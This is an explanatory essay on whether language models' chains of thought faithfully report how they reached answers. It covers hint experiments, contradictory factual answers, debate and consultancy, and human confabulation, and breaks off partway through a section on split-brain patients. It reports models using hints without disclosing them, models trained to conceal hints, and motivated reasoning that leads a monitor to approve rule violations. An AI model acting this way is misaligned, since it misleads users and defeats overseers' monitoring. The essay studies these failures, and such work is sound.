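# Rationalizing an answer you were handed versus explaining one you reached

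## Reaching an answer, being given one, and explaining either

A language model can explain an answer it worked out itself, or argue for one that came from an instruction, a hint or earlier text, and the two explanations may read alike. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long dealt with the same problem in people. It matters in AI research because people use a model's stated reasons to decide whether to accept its answer, and because some proposals for supervising strong models have them argue in front of a weaker judge.

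A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt is the text it starts from, usually a question with some instructions. The chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls these chains "streams of synthetic text". The "large reasoning models" that appeared around 2024 are language models specially trained to reason this way.

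Each new word a model writes depends on all the text before it, so an answer in the prompt can affect everything the model writes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe this process as two draws. The model draws a chain of thought *c* from a distribution that depends on the prompt *x*, then draws an answer *y* from one that depends on both *x* and *c*. Adding a hint *h* before the question can shift both distributions. The hint can affect which fact the model recalls first, which comparison it makes and whether it goes back to check. It is also still in the text when the model writes its final answer, though nothing in the procedure forces the model to mention it.

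In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) put the answer into the prompt in three ways: a remark that an expert favours one option, a formatting tag that labels one option as correct, and a prefill, which is text inserted into the model's own turn as if the model had already given that answer.

### One question, four cases

One example is the question "Which of these planets has the shortest day?" with the options (A) Jupiter, (B) Saturn, (C) Earth and (D) Mars. The right answer is A, because Jupiter turns once in a little under ten hours and Saturn in about ten and a half.

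Suppose the model works out the answer. It writes down the four rotation periods as it recalls them, compares them and arrives at A. If it had recalled a longer period for Jupiter, it would have answered differently.

Now suppose the user openly tells the model to argue for B. The model points out that Saturn bulges at the equator more than any other planet, and that fast rotation makes planets bulge. Both statements are true, but the argument leaves out that Saturn bulges so much in large part because it is much less dense than Jupiter.

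In another run, nobody asks for an argument, but the prompt includes the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B." The model writes the same lines about the bulge and answers B without mentioning the professor. It would have answered A without that sentence. Researchers call such a prompt a biased context because it contains a cue that favours one answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. The resulting B is a hint-driven answer.

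In the final case, the prompt contains only the question, but the model already has the answer "Jupiter" before it writes any reasoning. It then writes a comparison of rotation periods, perhaps word for word the one it wrote when it actually compared them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this a pre-committed answer.

People often confuse three questions about these cases: where the answer came from, whether it was fixed before the model began writing its reasons, and whether the reader knows.

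| Case | Where the answer came from | Fixed before the reasons? | Does the reader know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | The question | No | Yes, if the text can be trusted |
| Told to argue for B | The instruction | Yes | Only if the reader sees the instruction |
| Nudged by a hint | The hint, at least in part | Sometimes | Not from the explanation |
| Answers at once, explains later | The question | Yes | Not from the explanation |

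The model that compares rotation periods and the one that had "Jupiter" ready both have a reached answer, because they got it from the question itself. The other two support an assigned answer, which came from outside. Grouping the models by timing instead of origin gives a different result, and the evidence on timing is mixed.

Cox and colleagues tested whether five fairly small models committed to an answer before reasoning, using four kinds of two-option question. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations, at the last point before the reasoning starts. On questions about sports, social conduct and anachronisms, the probe usually predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most,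 so the models were presumably working out some of the answer as they wrote. The reasoning could also change an answer that was fixed beforehand. When the researchers swapped in a chain of thought with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

Larger models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models. On questions that mostly call for recall, they could read the final answer from the activations very early in the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of their readings began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning typically moves from shifting guesses to a stable answer, often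 in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. A model can therefore reach an answer before it writes any of its reasons, or partway through writing them.

A model that answers B because of the professor's hint did not necessarily settle on B first and then write a justification for it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took explanations that a model had written under a hint and cut them off after each sentence. They pasted each opening part into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue it a hundred times. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more sentences were included. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices that together lead to the answer. Still, the outcome does seem to be partly determined from the start, since Mirtaheri and Belkin's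 probes, which they applied before any reasoning, predicted better than chance whether a model would switch to the hinted option.

### Faithful, plausible, rationalized, confabulated

Discussing the third question, what the reader knows, requires two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the answer. In their example, a court uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who takes a convincing explanation for the model's real reasoning may be worse off than one who reads no explanation. They also argue that asking people how good an explanation looks can never measure faithfulness, because it measures plausibility.

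Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation in words compresses a very large computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nearly every explanation tested would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Zaman and Srivastava apply the point to hints, arguing that a chain of thought that leaves out the professor may be incomplete but still accurate about the steps it reports. That seems right, but the omission is a serious one in the planet example, because the professor is the reason the answer is B and not A.

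Rationalization means giving reasons for an answer that those reasons did not produce. The reasons may still be true and even strong. The paragraph about Saturn's bulge is a rationalization both when the user asks for it and when the professor's remark prompts it. In the first case, a reader who saw the instruction to argue for B knows why the model supports B and has no reason to read the paragraph as an account of how the model reached B. In the second, a reader who saw only the explanation would take it as such an account. The pre-committed "Jupiter" is harder to classify. If stored knowledge of rotation periods produced the answer immediately, an explanation that recites those periods comes after the answer but is roughly right about what produced it.

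Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or past. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti stresses in *Stranger than Fiction* that nobody confabulates on purpose; a person who knows the account is untrue is lying. In the essay *Confabulation*, a member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya and cites Tim's confidence and experience, though Arya has as much of both. The preference came from unconscious associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance, and the respectable reasons make the bias harder to find. The hinted model's explanation has much the same structure, but whether a model can be sincere is an open question, so the word fits awkwardly. Cox and colleagues use it in a narrower sense, for inventing false premises that support an answer. After they pushed one model's activations towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

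### The counterfactual test

Nobody can rerun the panel member's decision with only Arya's ethnicity changed, but that kind of experiment is easy with a model, and it is the standard way to find out whether a hint mattered. Researchers ask the model the same question with and without the hint and compare the answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin label a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted answer when given the hint, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer despite a hint toward another, and "aligned" if it gives the hinted answer both times. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied the same rule for influence to 12 models, 498 questions and six types of hint, and counted 10,276 influenced answers in 35,856 hinted runs.

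The rule can count a hint as influential when it had no effect, because models usually generate their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model picks Saturn on 30% of runs without a hint, and a hint pointing to Saturn doesn't change that rate. The chance that the model gives another answer without the hint and Saturn with it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, so the rule would wrongly count the hint as an influence on about one in five such questions.

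Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model got wrong on its own but right after a hint towards the correct answer, without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They then ran the problems again without the hint. The model solved 59% of them in a single new run, and got only 25% to 29% wrong twice in a row. It could therefore solve most of these problems unaided, so a switch from wrong to right between one pair of runs is weak evidence of what the model can do.

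There are decent remedies. Macar and colleagues ran each question a hundred times with the hint and a hundred times without, and kept the questions where the hint raised the hinted answer's share by at least ten percentage points. In the made-up Saturn example, that comparison would correctly show a difference of about zero. *CRoS* (2026) instead hints only at wrong answers, on questions the model gets right by itself. The questions are open-ended, so a lucky guess is unlikely to match the hint. Turning the randomness off also makes the answers with and without the hint repeatable, but it shows only one of the many chains of thought the model might have written.

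More runs do not help with the aligned group, where the hint agrees with what the model would have said anyway. If the professor's opinion is A instead, the model answers A with or without the hint, so the test finds no difference. But on the hinted run, the model may have compared the rotation periods, or it may have taken the professor's word and written a comparison to fit. The test measures whether the answer depended on the hint, and in this group that does not show how the model reached its answer on that run.

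A switch also doesn't show when the model chose its answer. Angdembay and colleagues established from their runs that the answer differed under the hint and that the text did not mention the hint, but they are careful to call it an inference that the model had already chosen the answer when it wrote its reasoning.

### Debate and consultancy

In most of these experiments the reader is a researcher who can rerun the model, but two methods for supervising AI put the reader in a weaker position. Debate is a protocol in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, a weaker person or model that decides after hearing them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Both agents see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and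 one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to fight over, rather than survey everything relevant to both places. In this original design each agent chooses its own answer, and the two may agree, whereas later experiments usually assigned the sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of debate from methods of the same name in which several models discuss a problem and vote.

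In consultancy, one model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. They meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, where the people giving approval cannot tell true answers from false ones. A consultant assigned the wrong answer is in the same position as the model told to argue for Saturn, and a judge who knows the rules knows that the consultant did not choose its side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and open debate, where one of the two debaters does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward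 Stronger Models* points out that consultancy may look artificially weak in a comparison when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like consultancy. Open consultancy is the closer match because usually nobody has assigned that model a side, although a hint in the prompt can have the same effect as assigning one.

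How much this should worry a reader depends on what explanations are for. One view is that an explanation reports how the answer came about, and is defective if it gives the wrong cause, however good its reasons. Another is that people also put their reasons together afterwards, so a model that does so is failing a standard people do not meet either. This view draws on psychological work such as the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made. A third view, common in the courtroom, is that a judge can weigh an argument by its evidence and logic without knowing whether the speaker believes it or where the conclusion came from.

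## The view that an explanation must report what produced the answer

The hinted model's paragraph about Saturn's bulge contains only true statements, but a reader wrongly infers from it that these facts led the model to its answer. Some people think an explanation must report what produced the answer because that is its whole purpose, so they consider the paragraph misleading.

The false belief matters because people use explanations to predict what a system will do and to repair it. Anyone who accepts the paragraph would expect the model to answer B again, but it will answer A without the professor's remark. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning is that the road ahead is clear, engineers will look for the fault in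 the wrong place.

Readers also misjudge how strong the answer is as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the four planets are equally likely to be right, and knows that a model working from the question picks Saturn 90% of the time when Saturn is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. Seeing that model answer "Saturn" should raise the reader's confidence in Saturn from 25% to about 86%. If the model answers "Saturn" because of a remark that is just as likely to appear when Saturn is wrong, the reader's confidence should stay at 25%. The facts about the bulge are still evidence, but weaker than they seem, because a model biased towards Saturn will tend to give facts that support Saturn and leave out the planet's low density.

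Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must be sound, meaning they follow the accepted rules of logic, probability or law. They must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. The explanation must also be complete, so it has to include all the causes that matter. In their example, a model is adding the sides of a right triangle, 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy 32 into its last step, where it would otherwise have written 30, without mentioning the false line.

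The demand for soundness goes beyond faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, since a model can accurately report a bad inference. The other two conditions bear on Saturn. The paragraph fails on completeness because it omits the professor. It may also fail on relevance, depending on how the hint worked. If the hint nudged the model through a series of small choices, the sentences about the bulge may have helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues ask only for enough to understand or predict what the model does, not for an account of every internal computation. They also show that people rely on chains of thought for this purpose. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

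### Hints that models use and do not mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) designed the experiment that most later work adapts, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard and added cues to the prompts that had no bearing on which answer was correct. In one version, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice examples, and the researchers reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one always came first. In another, the prompt suggested an answer.

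According to Barez and colleagues' summary, the models often picked the option in the favoured position, and their explanations never mentioned the reordering. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models also changed their arguments to support the biased answer. One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. It is, because the eighteen is the penalty area in football, but a model biased towards "implausible" wrote that the phrase is not a common one in soccer.

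Later reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, so they have more room to mention a hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of two of them, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and checked whether a model that used the hint said so in its reasoning. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Another was invented metadata containing an answer, and a more worrying one was a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by an answer. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one.

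Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. For the more worrying kinds of hint, such as the one about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also mentioned hints less often when the question was harder. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes the mundane explanation that statements in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help with that.

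These percentages probably understate how often models disclose a hint when it points to the right answer. Angdembay and colleagues' reruns showed that a model will often solve a question on a second attempt after failing it once, even without a hint. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be an accurate record of how the model solved the problem. This is less of a concern with hints towards wrong answers, which Anthropic's next experiments used.

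The researchers first tried to use training to raise the share of hint-driven answers that mentioned the hint. They rewarded Claude for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that a model that relies more on its written reasoning will include more of the true causes in it. The share rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

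They then rewarded models for choosing the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, the hint favours "fish" over the correct answer, "obesity". The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. The questions were artificial, as Anthropic acknowledges, and easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought.

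### Contradictory answers without a hint

A model can misreport its reasons even when nobody has planted a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases using 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about fairly obscure rivers, films, books and the like. The two values in each pair were close but different, so the correct answer was "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Each model answered each question ten times.

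In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments would have no reason to suspect anything.

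One contradictory pair could be an accident, so the researchers set strict criteria. The share of correct answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. The model also had to show a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of comparison, and the question it did worse on had to be one where the lean pointed to the wrong answer. These are the shares of pairs that met all the criteria:

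| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

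Reasoning models mostly did better, though more reasoning did not always help. With a smaller reasoning allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information. With a larger one, it kept reasoning and sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no. When the researchers collected far more answers from eight of the models with low rates of unfaithfulness, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so most were not statistical flukes.

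The cause is less certain than the contradiction. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from those facts to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely than rationalization, partly because models often gave consistent facts for one version of a question and varied them for the other, for instance by giving the same film different release dates. Probes also detected part of the bias before the reasoning began. Even so, Arcuschin and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and the abstract of the 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* still uses that word.

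If they are right, these are rationalizations of answers that nobody assigned. A model's explanation may therefore omit what caused its answer even when the model chose that answer itself. However, the low rates suggest that the recent models seldom contradicted themselves this systematically on plain factual comparisons. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures, which count omissions only among answers that a hint had already changed.

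### Training a model to argue towards a conclusion

An explanation can report the model's reasoning accurately and still mislead if that reasoning was aimed at a fixed conclusion. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for emphasising the reasons for a desired conclusion and playing down those against it. They treat it as separate from unfaithfulness.

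They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests in one setting and for showing a consistent preference in the others, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. After training, they gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that called for the opposite behaviour, and told it to reason through the principles before answering.

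As training went on, the models followed the constitution less, and their reasoning became more strained. In one case, the model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. In another, it defended an immediate payoff, despite a principle favoring long-term benefit, on the grounds that it might not even need the thing in a year. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the scores rose over training in all five settings. To check the scores, one of the authors rated 50 examples by hand and came within one point of the larger model on 46.

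The experiment then measured how the reasoning affected a monitor, an untrained copy of the small model that judged whether each response respected the constitution. In a growing number of cases, the monitor spotted a violation when it saw only the constitution and the answer, but approved the same answer once it also saw the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of this situation, in which a convincing explanation leaves a judge worse off than no explanation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the reasoning misled it on at most 2 of about 60 examples, so the damage depended heavily on how capable the monitor was.

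The evidence comes from one small model, with each experiment run once. The main prompt also asked the model what it thought the right response was before taking it through the principles, which can lead it to choose an answer first and then argue for it. The trend usually held under a stricter prompt without that question, though less smoothly. The result is a problem for the view that an explanation must report what produced the answer, because a reader who asked only for a true record of the model's reasoning might get one and still be misled, unless it included the training that had biased the reasoning.

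### Measurements from 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are now old. In early 2026, *Lie to Me* repeated Anthropic's test on models with downloadable weights, most of them newer. All its hints pointed to wrong answers. For each answer that a hint influenced, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, well above Anthropic's figure. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a claim of unauthorized access to the answer key 79.4% of the time and a remark about the automated grader 77.7% of the time. They acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the answer themselves in an earlier conversation 35.5%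 of the time. Models disclosed apparent cheating more readily than social pressure, but professors' opinions and earlier answers are much more common in ordinary conversations than leaked answer keys.

DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*. The later study used more explicit hints, a different judge and possibly a different version of R1. The choice of judge alone can change the results a great deal. *Lie to Me* also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and then put unclear cases to three other models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's remark, it gave 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, compared three methods on the same answers and found that agreement between two of them was barely better than chance for this type of hint.

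The disagreement is informative because the two methods test for different things. The word search passes any reasoning that mentions the professor's belief, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on it. Much of the gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor in passing but bases the answer on other grounds. Someone reading that reasoning would know the hint was there, but not that it determined the answer.

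By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought influenced by a hint mentioned it, but only about 28.6% of the final answers to the user did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Lie to Me* suggests that models suppress the information, but the count alone cannot establish that, because a short answer omits most of the reasoning behind it. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer usually gets an explanation that leaves out the hint.

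Developers' own reports are more favourable. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic calls the model's verbalized reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This helps someone who wants to predict what the model will do next, but it is a weaker property than faithfulness. A paragraph that argues for Saturn before the model answers "Saturn" reflects its subsequent behaviour perfectly, even if the professor influenced the answer.

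### Is the demand too strict?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to how researchers test for faithfulness. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist points out that nobody knows how a large model really reaches its conclusions, so no experiment can compare the written reasoning with the real process. Researchers instead test a simple causal picture in which the question produces the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone produces the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's terms, where *x* is the prompt, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, the picture requires that

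p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*y* | *c*).

Once the chain is written, in other words, the prompt makes no further difference to the answer.

According to nostalgebraist, this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for an honest explanation. It is not necessary because one internal process may produce both the text and the answer, as with the pre-committed "Jupiter". It is not sufficient because the answer might depend on the text in a hidden way, for instance if the word choices encode a different argument from the visible one.

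A thought experiment in the essay shows how odd this condition can be. An experimenter asks you which language people speak most in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time to give the final answer. If you correctly answer "French", the experimenter calls you unfaithful because your answer did not follow from "your" reasoning. Some studies insert errors into a model's reasoning in this way and count it against the model if its answer stays correct.

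This is a good objection to tests that tamper with the reasoning, but it is a weak defense of the hinted model's explanation. The professor's remark was in the prompt, so it was an input to whatever process produced the text and the answer, yet the text doesn't mention it.

The causal picture also fails to be sufficient for a plainer reason than secret codes. Suppose the answer does depend on the chain of thought alone. With a hint *h* in the prompt, the probability of an answer is then

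p(*y* | *x*, *h*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*, *h*) · p(*y* | *c*),

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. The hint appears only in the first factor. It makes chains that argue for B more likely, and the answer B then follows from the text exactly as it should. Every step leads to the next, and the reader still does not learn why the model argued for B. This is what happened to the sentence about Wayne Rooney, where the bias changed the argument along with the answer. The essay originally described Turpin and colleagues' explanations as roughly constant while the answers varied, and nostalgebraist has since withdrawn that description, while standing by the essay's broader conclusions.

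Nostalgebraist also expects serious unfaithfulness mainly where training pushes a model to hide its reasons. Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints is some evidence against this. By the company's account, it rewarded the models for the answer and gave no extra reward for hiding the hint, but they still hardly ever mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava raise a related objection. They took chains of thought that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, on questions that require linking several facts, and applied other measures of faithfulness. In some models, more than half of the chains passed. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when given more computation at answer time, so some omissions may come from too little computation. However, chain length alone is a poor predictor of whether a model mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B had one of the shortest typical chains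 and acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest and acknowledged them 56.9% of the time.

### Hints that take some working out

Anthropic had acknowledged as a limitation that its questions did not require a chain of thought. A hint such as "the answer is A" does not require one either, so a model can act on it without writing anything about it. The evaluation organisation METR took up this limitation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which examined what happens when the model has to decipher the hint. One of its 131 clues was a note in a software log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

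The questions were hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers used only those that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. For each clue, they measured how confidently the model could name the answer the clue pointed to without writing any reasoning. They classed a clue as trivial if that confidence was 99% or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three clues they borrowed from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

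METR's results depended on what it required of the explanation. The model did not reliably acknowledge that it was using a clue, even when the clue was complex. METR then relaxed the standard so that a chain of thought could also pass by showing every major step of the reasoning. Only three of the 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning plausibly failed this standard. A separate model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used one. It did almost as well on trivial clues.

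This is reassuring for someone who wants to catch a model misbehaving, since an elaborate plan is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know where an answer came from. METR illustrates its relaxed standard with an invented chain of thought in which the model attributes part of the calculation to a dream. The text meets the standard because it contains all the arithmetic, even though it gives a false source for part of it. The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the model had honestly solved the problem. If only one answer in a hundred used a clue, about four flags in five would be false alarms.

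The experiment also relied on a prompt that the researchers call rather unnatural. They wrote it to make models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Even so, the experiment reasonably suggests that models are most likely to omit a cause when it is simple enough to act on without writing anything down, such as an expert's opinion or a user's stated preference.

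### When the instruction is in the open

None of these experiments openly told a model to defend a given answer. Turpin and colleagues, Anthropic and *Lie to Me* all planted a cue and checked whether the model disclosed it, while Arcuschin and colleagues planted no cue. METR's prompt pushed models to use the clue, but the task was still to solve the problem. Howe and Carroll came closest to assigning a conclusion, which they did through training that the monitor's instructions did not mention.

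An open instruction to argue for B separates completeness from causal relevance, two of the conditions that Barez and colleagues combine. The account is complete if the reader can see the instruction. The reasons are still causally irrelevant, because the model would defend B even if any one of them turned out to be false. On a strict reading of the view, the text fails as an explanation, though nobody offered it as one.

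Whether readers are any safer in that position needs to be tested. Showing them the instruction should remove most of the harm if it comes from concealment. But if the harm comes from one-sided selection, it may persist, because readers who know which side a model is arguing still lack the facts it left out, such as Saturn's low density. Howe and Carroll's small monitor was given the constitution and still approved violations after reading the arguments for them, but it was not told that training had settled the conclusion beforehand. A direct test would give that information to one group of readers but not another, and compare how often the same arguments misled each group.

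## The view that people reconstruct their reasons afterwards

If we require an explanation to report what produced an answer, we assume that the speaker can know what that was. Some psychologists doubt that people usually can. They think that people explaining a choice usually work out what would normally lead someone to make it, and sincerely give that as their reason, rather than recalling how they made it. If they are right, explaining your own answer is much like defending one that somebody handed you.

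### Explaining yourself as an observer would

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

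In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first detergent that came to mind. Memorizing a related pair, such as "ocean-moon" for "Tide", doubled the rate of target answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

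An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows people crediting the wrong cause. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Some people had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

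Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer questions about their reasons with a theory about what usually causes what. Someone who enjoyed a party says, "I liked the people". According to Nisbett and Wilson, this person may simply have asked why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that none of their worst enemies were there. An explanation produced this way will be plausible, but it is faithful only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

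If this account is right, people should explain their own judgments no better than an outsider could. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, whether it mentioned an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence such ratings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

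| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers very accurately described what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders did so just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that a good academic record suggests intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

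The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation compares group averages across only five facts. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both knew it, their self-knowledge would not show in the averages. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. The experiments were also a biased sample, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit, though, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, and that the studies cannot show that people could never be accurate.

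### Patients with a divided brain

Some shoppers in the store experiment might have known about the effect of position and been embarrassed to admit it. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients who could not have known the cause of what they did. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to control severe epilepsy. When a picture is flashed on the left side of a patient's view, it reaches only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand. A picture on the right reaches only the left half, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

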